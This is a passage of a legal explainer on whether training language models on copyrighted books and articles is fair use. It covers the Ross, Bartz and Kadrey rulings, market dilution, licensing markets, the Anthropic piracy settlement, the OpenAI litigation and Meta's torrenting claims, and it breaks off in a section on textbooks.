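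Madigan's warning does not depend on whether the merger objection is right. Copyright in a novel is much harder to challenge than copyright in a headnote, so a court could accept the objection and still apply the rest of *Ross* to a model trained on novels.

### Creative works and whole copies

The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, usually favours language model developers less than it favoured Ross. Training corpora include novels and poems, which are highly creative, and Alsup counted this factor against Anthropic. They also include product manuals, scientific papers and news reports, for which the factor is more favourable to the developer. The factor seldom decides a case, and Ross lost even though it weighed in Ross's favour.

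Developers normally copy whole works, but this often doesn't rule out fair use under the third factor. HathiTrust and Google copied whole books and won because a search engine can only find phrases on pages that have been scanned. Leval added that the amount a company copies matters less than the amount it makes available to the public. Alsup reasoned similarly in *Bartz*, finding that this factor favoured Anthropic because training required an enormous quantity of text and the writers had not alleged that any of their text reached users.

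The Third Circuit's approach is less favourable to developers. Under *Ross*, a developer has to show that the copying was necessary for a legitimate purpose, and keeping the text away from users isn't enough. A company that publishes the weights of a model that has memorised whole books has an additional problem, because it may be making much more than snippets available.

### How far does *Ross* reach?

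Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed three differences between *Ross* and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's tool was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and the product competed more directly with the source. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the appeal judges emphasised the first difference, and that lawyers expected parties to test the court's reasoning in other cases almost immediately. The decision binds federal courts only within the Third Circuit, and most of the large suits over language models are in California and New York.

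The lack of direct competition probably helps developers most. A general model can write code, translate a letter and explain a tax form, and none of these uses replaces the novel *Sandman Slim*. Ross and Westlaw were both legal research tools, but it is hard to find a single purpose that a general model shares with a particular novel.

Generating new text is a less certain advantage for the fair-use case. Copyright aims in part to encourage new writing, and Alsup gave the new text great weight. But a model's text can also serve the same readers as the text it was trained on, whereas a list of old court opinions could not replace most kinds of writing. Bibas took no position on generative AI, noting that "only non-generative AI is before me today".

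Some of the court's reasoning applies to language models with little change. Developers cannot assume that copying is fair because it happens during training, or because users never receive the copied text. They also need a better justification than convenience. Ross had ten million free opinions and could have hired people to write questions about them. No developer could commission trillions of words, so developers of general models have a stronger argument that they need to copy. That argument would weaken if they could train equally good models on text they have permission to use.

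Necessity is also difficult to judge one work at a time. A developer could leave out almost any single book without making the model noticeably worse, but leaving out all copyrighted books might make it much worse. An author can therefore argue that the developer didn't need her book, and the developer can reply that it needed books in general. The music publishers suing Anthropic make the author's argument when they cite the company's statement that it had no particular need for their lyrics. *Ross* supports them, while *Bartz* supports judging the corpus as a whole.

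The first factor could therefore come out differently for different texts used to train the same model. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a web crawl that includes thousands of copied headnotes, then sells it to law firms as a replacement for Westlaw. Thomson Reuters could argue that the headnotes serve the same purpose in the chatbot as they did in Ross's search engine, and it might not make much difference that the chatbot writes its own answers. *Ross* would be much less useful to a novelist whose book was in the same crawl. *Warhol* directs courts to the use that each owner complains about, so the first factor could favour the company on the novel but not on the headnotes.

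## Does training harm the market for the works?

A developer can win on the first factor and still lose on the fourth, which concerns the effect of the copying on the market for a work or on the work's value. In 1985, the Supreme Court called this factor "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". Under *Campbell*, courts consider the market harm caused by the defendant's own copying and also what would happen to the market if copying of the same kind became widespread.

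Copyright owners say that training may harm the market for their works in three ways. Models may generate text that replaces a particular work, developers may avoid paying licence fees, and machine-written works may flood the market even if they don't copy existing ones, which is called market dilution. Two federal judges in California considered all three harms in June 2025, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and, two days later, Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The U.S. Copyright Office had examined the same harms a month earlier.

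| Claimed harm | Alsup | Chhabria | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that replace a work | The authors alleged none | Counts, but Llama did not do it | Counts |
| Lost licence fees | Does not count | Does not count | Counts where a market exists or is likely |
| Market dilution | Does not count | Counts, but the authors had no real evidence | Counts |

### Outputs that replace a work

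If a chatbot reproduces a cookbook's recipes word for word, some users will not buy the cookbook. Nobody seriously disputes that this kind of harm counts against fair use, so the argument is about how often it happens.

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta in *Kadrey*. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make its Llama models repeat their books, and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 in 60% of her tests of the model most prone to repeating the books, and she accepted that Llama would not reproduce any significant percentage of them. Judge Chhabria noted that Google had won the Google Books case although its snippets could add up to 16% of a book.

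That finding concerned only the thirteen authors' books. J. K. Rowling was not one of them, and Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model had memorised most of her first *Harry Potter* book. A copyright owner in her position could bring much better evidence.

In *Bartz*, where the authors had not alleged any infringing outputs, Alsup concluded that training "did not and will not displace demand for copies of Authors' works", as quoted in Mondaq's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision*.

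The Copyright Office thought the loss of sales was especially clear for text written to train models, such as sets of questions with good answers. A company that sells these has few customers besides model developers, so a developer who copies them without paying takes away its main source of income. The Office also worried about chatbots that look up documents while answering, since a summary may satisfy a reader who would otherwise have paid for the original. That harm comes mostly from retrieving the document, and a court could find the retrieval unfair without ruling against the training.

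### Are lost licence fees a harm?

Although an owner could have charged a fee whenever someone copies a work without paying, the owner was entitled to that fee only if the copying needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide. Lawyers call this the circularity problem. For example, a publisher might offer critics a $200 licence to quote from its novels. If a critic quotes three paragraphs without buying one, the fact that the publisher missed out on $200 doesn't prove that she needed a licence.

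The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* based nearly all of their market-harm argument on lost licensing fees. Chhabria held that it did not matter whether a market for licensing books to AI developers existed, because authors have no right to control a market for transformative uses. Alsup reached the same result in *Bartz*, writing that such a market is "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* objected that Alsup had treated the market as a future possibility when it already existed. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* pointed out that the statute refers to a work's "potential market".

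An older case, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), also supports owners. Scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles for their files, and the federal appeals court in New York rejected fair use, partly because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission to photocopy. To avoid the circularity problem, the court counted only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The Copyright Office applied this test to AI training. According to *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026), the trial judge in *Ross* also counted harm to a potential market for legal training data.

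The two lines of authority can be reconciled by looking at how transformative each use was. The scientists in *Texaco* used the articles much as any subscriber would. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the same appeals court considered an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced concert posters at a small size. It held that because the use was transformative, the poster company's lost fees didn't count, even though the publisher had tried to buy a licence. If training is as transformative as Alsup and Chhabria thought, a busy licensing market may not help owners much. It would help them more if a court found training only slightly transformative, as the appeals court in *Ross* did.

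### What developers have paid for

The table lists some early deals. The Copyright Office's study cites all of them except the Taylor & Francis sum, which comes from the publisher's parent company, Informa.

| Date | Owner | Buyer | Material | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press | OpenAI | Part of its archive of news stories | Not disclosed |
| 2023 | Shutterstock | Several companies | Images and other media | $104 million for the year |
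| May 2024 | Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | Academic works | About $10 million at first |
| August 2024 | Wiley | AI companies | Academic works | $44 million expected |
| August 2024 | Condé Nast | OpenAI | Articles from its magazines | Not disclosed |

These deals show that large companies will pay for some text and images, but it is less clear what they are paying for. The law professor Matthew Sag argues that agreements with major owners show a market for access to valuable content, but not a market for permissions across the whole internet. A publisher can supply clean files, articles from behind a paywall and new material as it appears, and a developer might pay for those even if training needed no licence. Shutterstock's chief executive said that many of its customers wanted pictures that were well described and legally obtained, which suggests that they were paying partly for quality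 and that some were paying for permission as well.

Meta's attempt to license books provides evidence for both sides. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them, so Meta evidently thought they were worth paying for. But most publishers couldn't license books for training because authors had kept that right, and only one publisher quoted a price. Meta gave up on licensing after confirming that a pirate library already had most of the books under negotiation.

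Chhabria thought these obstacles would disappear if developers had no free alternative, because publishers would acquire the rights from their authors and sell licences for thousands of books at a time. This is plausible for books and journals, where a few companies control large catalogues. Wiley confirmed that its authors could not opt out of its licensing deals, which suggests that a working market may not give authors much say.

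A market for ordinary web pages is much harder to imagine. Sag argues in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (2026) that clearing the rights to text on this scale is literally impossible. Finding a page's owner and agreeing a price would routinely cost more than the page is worth. People often point to ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, as a model. Sag replies that paying a few million people is very different from paying hundreds of millions, or even billions.

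The Copyright Office partly agreed. It thought that unlicensed training should count against fair use where licences are available to meet developers' needs. Where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, it thought there was no working market to harm, so the fourth factor may favour the developer. On this approach, a company could need permission for a Wiley textbook but not for a thousand comments on a cycling forum. People who write without expecting payment produced much of the text in a typical pretraining corpus, and they would have the weakest claim to be paid for it.

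### Why Chhabria took dilution seriously

Chhabria's third kind of harm is competition from books written with language models, which people can produce in a fraction of the time an author needs. This harm does not depend on licences or copied sentences, because a reader can buy a machine-written romance novel instead of one by a human even if the two have no sentence in common. If this happens often enough, writing romance novels stops being worth the effort, and copyright exists to protect the incentive to write.

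Meta replied that no court had decided a fair-use case on this basis. Chhabria explained that earlier cases usually compared one new work with one old one, so the indirect effect was too small to matter, whereas a language model can generate "literally millions of secondary works".

Meta also relied on *Sega*, which had allowed copying that led to competing games. Chhabria distinguished that case because Sega's rival had used only the functional parts of the code. Llama writes better prose because it trained on other people's prose, so its ability to compete with authors comes partly from their own expression.

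He expected some writers to suffer much more than others. Readers buy memoirs because of who wrote them, so Silverman's might be safe. Gardening guides and news articles are more exposed, because readers mostly want clear and accurate information from them. Machine-written mysteries would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

Chhabria thought that dilution would often decide the fourth factor, and therefore the case, in favor of copyright owners. In most circumstances, developers would then have to pay for the works they train on. He dismissed the suggestion that this would stop AI development, because Meta forecast revenue of between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion from generative AI over ten years. He thought non-profit training, for example for medical research, might be fair even if it caused some dilution.

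The Copyright Office had reached a similar view, while admitting that it was in "uncharted territory", because the statute refers to any "effect" on the market. Besides lost sales, it was concerned about streaming services that divide a fixed pool of royalties according to how often people play each song. Suppose a service pays out $1 million a month and listeners play human-made songs 100 million times in that month. If machine-made songs add 25 million plays and the pool stays the same size, human musicians receive $800,000.

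The Office's real example is less persuasive. In 2024, prosecutors charged a musician with using fraudulent streams of thousands of AI-generated songs to collect more than $10 million in royalties. The case shows that fake streams can take money from a royalty pool, but not that real listeners are choosing AI-generated songs over those by human musicians.

The Office also counted harm from imitations of an author's style. Copyright does not protect style, so a human novelist may write in the manner of Raymond Chandler and take some of his readers. Under the Office's view, the same competition would count against a developer that copied Chandler's books to train a model that imitates him. Copyright owners see this as consistent because they object to the copying, but it makes the legality of the copying depend on competition from a style they do not own.

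### Why Meta still won

The plaintiffs hardly mentioned dilution. It was not in their complaint or their own motion for summary judgment. When Meta moved for summary judgment, it presented expert testimony that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books, or of other books in the training data, in the period shortly afterwards. The plaintiffs responded with a few pages of an expert report, which mentioned articles about AI-generated books "flooding Amazon".

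Chhabria identified four gaps in this evidence:

- It did not show that Llama, as opposed to some other model, could write such books.
- It did not show what the books were, or whether they competed with Silverman's memoir or with Rachel Louise Snyder's book about domestic violence.
- It gave no estimate of how many sales the competition cost.
- It did not compare the threat from a model trained on copyrighted books with the threat from a model trained without them.

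Meta had the burden of proving fair use, and Chhabria accepted that it had not ruled out future harm. But once Meta had offered evidence that sales were unaffected, the authors needed evidence of their own. They argued that he could infer the harm, as an appeals court had done in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), but there an online library offered complete copies of books for free, so the effect on sales was obvious. To infer harm from Llama, Chhabria would have had to assume that people would use it to write books, that readers would buy those books instead of these authors' books in particular, and that training on copyrighted text had made those generated books meaningfully better.

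He therefore ruled for Meta, but only against these thirteen authors. They had sued on behalf of everyone whose copyrighted work Meta used to train Llama, but he ruled before deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action. If they had presented any evidence of dilution that a jury could rely on, he would have sent the question to trial. The Authors Guild (2025) called this a win "on technical grounds". The missing evidence is harder to supply than that phrase suggests, especially the comparison with a model nobody has trained.

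Chhabria's remarks about other cases do not bind any court. Edward Lee (2025), a law professor, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the passage on dilution was dicta, meaning comments the judge did not need to make to decide the case. Another judge who finds the reasoning convincing can still adopt it.

### Schoolchildren and Joan Didion

Alsup had rejected the dilution argument in a few sentences. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to an explosion of competing works. He reasoned that copyright law does not protect authors against that kind of competition.

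Chhabria called the comparison between training a language model and teaching with books "inapt". A teacher who uses novels in class may produce a few more novelists in twenty years, but one person with a language model can generate countless books almost at once.

The two judges' underlying disagreement was about whether quantity matters. Alsup considered competition from new, non-infringing books lawful, even if there were a million of them. Chhabria thought an effect that the law can ignore when it is small may defeat fair use when it is large. *Campbell* gives Chhabria's view some support, because it requires courts to consider what would happen if the copying were widespread. But it doesn't settle whether losing readers to a new book in the same genre is a kind of harm that counts against fair use.

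Dilution is also only loosely connected to the copying that owners sue over. A romance novelist whose book the developer never copied faces the same competition from machine-written romances as one whose book was in the corpus, but only the second can sue. Removing her book from the corpus would make almost no difference to that competition. Sag makes a related objection, that dilution is a collective harm while copyright gives individual owners rights in particular works. An owner can reply that the effect of any single copier always seems small, which is why courts applying *Campbell* consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

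### *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*

The next important ruling on these questions will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In April 2025, the federal courts sent him about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft to handle together. Several of the plaintiffs publish news, including The New York Times, The Intercept, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting. Ziff Davis, which publishes websites, is suing too, and the Authors Guild leads a group of writers who want to sue on behalf of other book authors. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

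By October 2026, both sides had asked Stein for summary judgment. The owners argue that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying works for training, some of them from pirated sources, and that ChatGPT's outputs can infringe too. OpenAI argues that the training was fair use and that the outputs do not infringe. The final briefs were due on 6 November. Oral argument was to follow, but Stein had not yet set a date. He had not ruled by 11 November, when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

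Sag expects the ruling to be the first in New York's federal circuit on whether training a language model is fair use, and the first anywhere on claims by news publishers. The appeals court above Stein decided *Texaco*, *Bill Graham*, *Google Books* and *Hachette*, so he has to follow them, whereas Chhabria could treat them only as useful examples.

*Google Books* may be the most difficult precedent for the newspapers. The appeals court accepted that a snippet could lose an author a sale if it gave a reader the one fact they wanted, such as the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. It did not count that loss, because copyright does not protect facts. Chhabria thought news was particularly vulnerable to dilution because readers mainly want to know what happened. If they get the same information from ChatGPT in different words, Stein may have to disregard much of the newspapers' loss, as the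 appeals court did with the author's lost sale.

Sag accepts, as an exception, that a court could count the harm if a company uses information from a particular source to build a direct substitute for it. If a chatbot presents the findings of a newspaper's six-month investigation, readers might have no reason to pay for the newspaper, and the newspaper might eventually have no reason to fund such investigations. This harm is narrower than dilution, and a publisher might be able to trace it to particular articles.

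### The Justice Department's case against dilution

On 1 September 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), urging Stein to reject any argument that training on copyrighted text violates copyright law. The statement is only advisory. It appears to be the federal government's first intervention in the suits over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

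The department called Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed". It mainly argues that courts must judge training and generating text separately because they are separate uses. The public never sees the copies made during training, so those copies cannot replace a book or an article. Outputs can compete with human writing, but they cause the relevant kind of harm only if they are substantially similar to a protected work. Nobody owns a form or genre such as the sonnet or the spy novel, so the author of one can't object to competition from another.

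The department illustrated the consequences of Chhabria's theory with Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. It argued that, on Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway something each time she published. This overstates Chhabria's position, since he wrote that the law might tolerate a little indirect competition. Didion could never have flooded the market for fiction by herself.

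Separating training from outputs causes a more serious problem for the department's own argument. Courts can weigh a use's public benefits under the fourth factor, and the department counted among those benefits the stories, songs and scripts that people write with language models, all of which are outputs. If Stein credits training with the good books that models help people write, it is hard to see why he should ignore the sales that human authors lose to those and other books.

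The department also called the reasoning in the Copyright Office's study "threadbare" and argued that courts owe the study no deference. In July 2025, HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025) noted that the Office had not yet issued a final version. Stein can still use arguments from either the study or the department if he finds them convincing.

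Much of the statement concerns policy. The department warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees, and that most of the money would go to established media companies. It added that paying would put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. The Copyright Office had considered the competition argument in 2025 and replied that licensing will always be easier for richer companies. It thought antitrust law would deal better with any abuse.

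### The friends of the court

On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which give the court the views of people and organisations outside the case. Of the 52 that arrived by the 30 October deadline, 26 supported the owners, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight were neutral (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*).

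The Association of American Publishers and three other publishing groups argued that if licences are practical and reasonably priced, a broad reading of fair use simply moves money from the people who invested in the works to an industry that took none of the risk. This would be a strong argument if Stein doubted that training is transformative. If he agrees with Alsup and Chhabria that it is, he would still have to find a reason not to apply *Bill Graham* to accept the argument.

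Writers and their allies were on both sides. The Writers Guilds and PEN America supported the owners, as did the film-maker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Authors Alliance, the American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported OpenAI. Rijo summarises a neutral brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation thought that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. On this view, a website would have a claim if a chatbot repeated its pages to readers who might otherwise have visited, but not if the model only learned from them.

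### Measuring displacement

In Albanese's account of the dispute, the owners in the OpenAI case submitted a study suggesting that AI-generated books were displacing human-written ones. The authors in *Kadrey* had lost for lack of evidence of market harm. OpenAI argued that the study's author had not disclosed a conflict of interest over funding. The author denied having one, but the owners did not oppose OpenAI's request to strike the study, and Stein struck it in October 2026. The ruling was about the alleged conflict, so it is not evidence of whether the study's findings were right.

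Meta's sales evidence has limits too. It covered only a short period after Llama 3 came out in April 2024, and a flood of competing books could take longer to build up. Looking at one model's release also would not show the combined effect of all the models on the market on book sales.

A better study might compare types of book that machines write often with types they rarely write. Suppose sales of human-written romance novels fell by 12% over two years, while sales of memoirs fell by 4%. If nothing else affected the two differently, machine-written books would account for the 8-point difference. But Chhabria's test compares the market with one where developers still train language models on other text. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have caused 6 of those points anyway, training on the copyrighted books was responsible for only 2. Evidence that AI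 is hurting authors would therefore not be enough on its own to show that training on their books caused the harm.

Meta told Judge Chhabria that it needed whole books because they made Llama better, which helped it on the third fair-use factor. He pointed out that the same argument hurt it on the fourth, because a model that learns more from copyrighted books competes better with them. A developer that instead argues the books made little difference to how well its model writes will have trouble explaining why it copied them.

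## Does it matter that the copies came from pirate libraries?

In June 2025 a judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but two months later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Meta took books from some of the same pirate libraries, but the judge in its case ruled that both the downloading and the training were fair use. The companies had used their downloads differently, and the judges also disagreed about whether downloading needs a justification separate from the training.

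### From Books3 to bulk downloads

Books3, the collection of pirated books in the Pile, dates from 2020. Van der Sar reports in *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*, on the news site TorrentFreak, that the books came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Anyone who downloaded the whole Pile for its scientific papers also got the pirated books.

Developers also used much larger pirate libraries. The table combines facts from Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Fair Use*, 2025) and Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey*.

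| Date | Company | Source | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Anthropic | Books3 | 196,640 books |
| June 2021 | Anthropic | Library Genesis (LibGen) | At least 5 million copies of books |
| July 2022 | Anthropic | Pirate Library Mirror | At least 2 million copies of books |
| October 2022 | Meta | LibGen | The database, to test whether its books were useful for training |
| Early 2024 | Meta | Anna's Archive | A compilation of pirate libraries, including LibGen |

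Companies often download collections of this size by torrent. BitTorrent, the system Meta used, divides files into small pieces and fetches them from many other users' computers. By default, it may also upload the pieces it already has, during and after the download, and it gives faster downloads to users who upload. A company that torrents a pirate library may therefore supply pirated books to strangers, which involves the distribution right as well as the reproduction right.

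### Bought and pirated books in *Bartz*

Anthropic could have bought the books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons but kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of print books for scanning instead.

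Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair use because each scan replaced a paper book, which Anthropic then destroyed, and nobody outside the company received a scan. He found that copyright gave the authors no right to charge more for a digital copy, though they might have preferred to. A company that kept the paper books, or passed its scans to a business partner, could not rely on the same reasoning.

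Anthropic argued that it had copied the pirated books for a single purpose, training. Alsup found a second purpose, building a permanent library. The company planned to keep everything "forever", trained on only some of the books, and kept others after deciding never to train on them. Its engineers could also open and search the books. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) quotes him as writing that not every copy was "even necessary nor used for training LLMs". He distinguished *Sega* because the company in that case had bought the game cartridges it copied.

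He also found market harm, because each pirated copy replaced one that Anthropic could have bought. Buying the same book later did not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

Sookman (2025) points out in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* that the ruling left open whether fair use would cover a developer who downloaded a pirated book, trained on it at once and then deleted it. Alsup doubted that any developer could justify this when the book was on sale, but he did not need to decide.

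### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a class, and the parties settled before trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval in an order filed on 20 July 2026, the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). To qualify, a book had to meet these conditions:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror. A copy in Books3 was not enough.
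- It had an ISBN or ASIN, the identification numbers that publishers and Amazon use.
- Its owner had registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.
- It was on the settlement's official list of works.

The list has 482,460 works, although Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies. Duplicates explain part of the difference. For example, the company had five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*. The registration rule excluded many other copies. A novelist who never registered her book gets nothing from the settlement, but she keeps any claim she has.

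Owners in the class gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed works, including copying for training. They kept any claims over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025, so the settlement is not a licence for future training. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, but it does not have to destroy any models.

Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of either library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that it trained some language models on portions of both, so those may have been models it never released commercially. If the statement is right, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over copies it had not used to train any commercial model.

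By April 2026, owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against the final settlement. Two law firms are also appealing against their exclusion from about $101 million in lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

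### Why settle after winning on training?

Split evenly among 482,460 works, $1.5 billion is about $3,109 per work, before fees and costs. An author may have to share this amount with a publisher. The table compares it with the statutory damages a jury could have awarded for the same list. The law allows one award per work, so five copies of *The Herd* would count once.

| Per work | Basis | Total for 482,460 works |
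|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary statutory minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | Settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum if the infringement was not wilful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum if it was wilful | $72.4 billion |

Winning on training did not reduce these totals, because the remaining claim concerned the library. The evidence of wilfulness was also strong. Ben Mann, the co-founder who downloaded LibGen, knew its books were pirated.

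If Anthropic thought it had an even chance of losing at trial, a $1.5 billion settlement would equal its expected loss from an award of about $6,200 per work, which is only 4% of the maximum. A company might settle for more than its expected loss to avoid a verdict it could not survive. The maximum award was $72.4 billion, while Alsup's June 2025 ruling put Claude's annual revenue at more than $1 billion.

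The authors had reasons to settle too. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the decision that let them sue as a class. If the court had agreed, most authors would have had to bring their own cases or give up. Even if the authors had won, a court might have ruled that a multibillion-dollar award was so large that it violated Anthropic's constitutional right to due process. Some authors still consider about $3,000 per title small compensation for the continuing threat from AI, as Veltman (2026) reported for NPR in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*.

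The settlement shows how expensive a large collection of pirated books can be when the copyright owners registered their works on time and can sue together, but it sets no precedent on whether piracy defeats fair use.

### Does each copy need its own justification?

Alsup relied on *Warhol*, under which courts must judge each use of a work separately. In his view, a company that puts a pirated book in its library and later copies it for training has used the book twice. The Copyright Alliance criticised his ruling on training but welcomed this part of the decision.

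Chhabria disagreed with him in *Kadrey* two days later. He accepted that downloading and training are different uses, but held that a court must consider the download in light of its ultimate purpose. Because Meta downloaded the books to train Llama, which was a highly transformative use, he found the downloading transformative too. He also rejected the idea that fair use requires starting with an authorised copy. He reasoned that calling a download piracy assumes it was unlawful, which a court can't determine without deciding whether it was fair use.

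In the judge's view, the source could still matter under the four fair-use factors. It might show bad faith, though the Supreme Court has doubted whether bad faith is relevant to fair use. It would also count against Meta if the downloads had helped the pirate libraries, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the plaintiffs offered no evidence of this.

Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, takes a similar position in the OpenAI litigation. He treats a developer's use of "unsavory sources" as a matter for the fourth factor, "not a distinct use", and accepts that lawful access may be relevant there in some cases. On this approach, the harm from one download looks small, because a developer that takes a $20 novel from LibGen costs the publisher at most one sale. But courts also have to consider what would happen if the practice became widespread, and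 the loss would be much larger if every critic, researcher and software company with a transformative purpose could stop buying books.

A critic who steals that novel from a shop to review it commits theft but does not infringe copyright, because she makes no copy. If she downloads it from LibGen, she does make a copy, and it is hard to see why writing a fair review afterwards should excuse that. She needed the copy to read the book, which is what the publisher sells it for. A developer can answer that nobody at the company reads the books it downloads for training. That answer is stronger for Meta, on the facts Chhabria had, than for Anthropic, which had a searchable library.

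The rulings therefore conflict partly because the facts of the cases differed. Chhabria found no evidence that Meta had downloaded books for anything besides training and related experiments. The copyright owners suing Meta are now looking for such evidence, and have asked for records of an employee book club and the contents of an internal folder called "ML Books", Van der Sar reports. Meta replied that the book-club request came too late and that it was investigating the folder.

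Alsup's position is stronger for books that a company keeps and never trains on, because no transformative purpose excuses the copying. For books that go straight into training, Chhabria's reading fits *Google Books*, in which the court judged Google's scans by the search engine they made possible. But Google had borrowed its books from libraries, so that case did not test a pirated source. The Third Circuit's statement in *Ross* that ease does not justify copying also helps copyright owners here. Anthropic's later purchases show that a developer can buy millions of books if it has to.

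A rule requiring lawful access would bring authors little money. Many of the books Anthropic bought were second-hand, and an author normally earns nothing when someone resells a copy.

### The torrenting claims against Meta

Chhabria's ruling did not cover the claim that Meta had uploaded the authors' books while torrenting. That claim does not depend on training, so the authors hope it will lead to a result like *Bartz*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How Kadrey seeks to become Bartz II* (2025). Uploading may also be harder to excuse than training, because a copy used for training replaced at most one sale to Meta, while an uploaded book could reach people who wanted to read it.

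A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent uploading after a download had finished, but it apparently did not prevent uploading during the download. Meta argues that uploading some data would not prove that it uploaded these authors' books. BitTorrent sends files in small pieces, so it may be hard to show that Meta distributed a copy of any particular novel.

In March 2026, Chhabria "reluctantly" let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to infringement by other BitTorrent users. His *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026) explains that the way torrenting works might give Meta a defence to the distribution claim that would not defeat the new one. A recent Supreme Court decision about the internet provider Cox may affect the new claim. The news service MLex notes that the decision's relevance could be limited, because Cox's subscribers shared the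 files in that case, whereas the authors object to Meta's own use of BitTorrent.

Meta also says that any uploading was fair use because it was "part-and-parcel" of obtaining the books for training. It describes uploading as "an inherent characteristic" of BitTorrent, and says that torrents were the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk. Publishers in related suits tried to disprove the claim about BitTorrent by asking how OpenAI and Anthropic had set up their torrent software. *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, by Van der Sar, reports that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied the request because the publishers' expert could test the software instead. Meta's argument that uploading was unavoidable is much weaker if users can turn uploading off.

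On 11 September 2026, Hixson ordered Meta to hand over the command histories of the servers it had used for torrenting. These may show how Meta configured its torrenting software. In October he ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent LibGen and Anna's Archive, and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it later deleted (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026)).

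Some of the evidence may help Meta. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) reports that one engineer downloaded about seven million LibGen files directly in 2023. A direct download copies a file without uploading it to other users, so those downloads would not support the distribution claim.

Chhabria will consider certifying a class only if the authors' torrenting claims get past summary judgment. The publisher Entrepreneur Media raises the same contributory claim in a separate suit, which is due to go to trial in spring 2027.

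## Where do copyrighted textbooks fit?

Textbooks usually make up a small part of a pretraining corpus, but developers value them more than ordinary web pages, and publishers and authors filed four lawsuits over them in 2026. The fair-use factors are harder to apply to textbooks than to novels. Developers benefit because anyone may use the facts and methods in a textbook, but a chatbot that explains those facts well may replace the book, which strengthens the copyright owners' case.

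### Why developers want them and how they get them

A good textbook defines each term before using it and works through examples one step at a time. Its editors have often had several editions to correct mistakes. A forum post about the same topic may skip the step that confuses people, or get it wrong.

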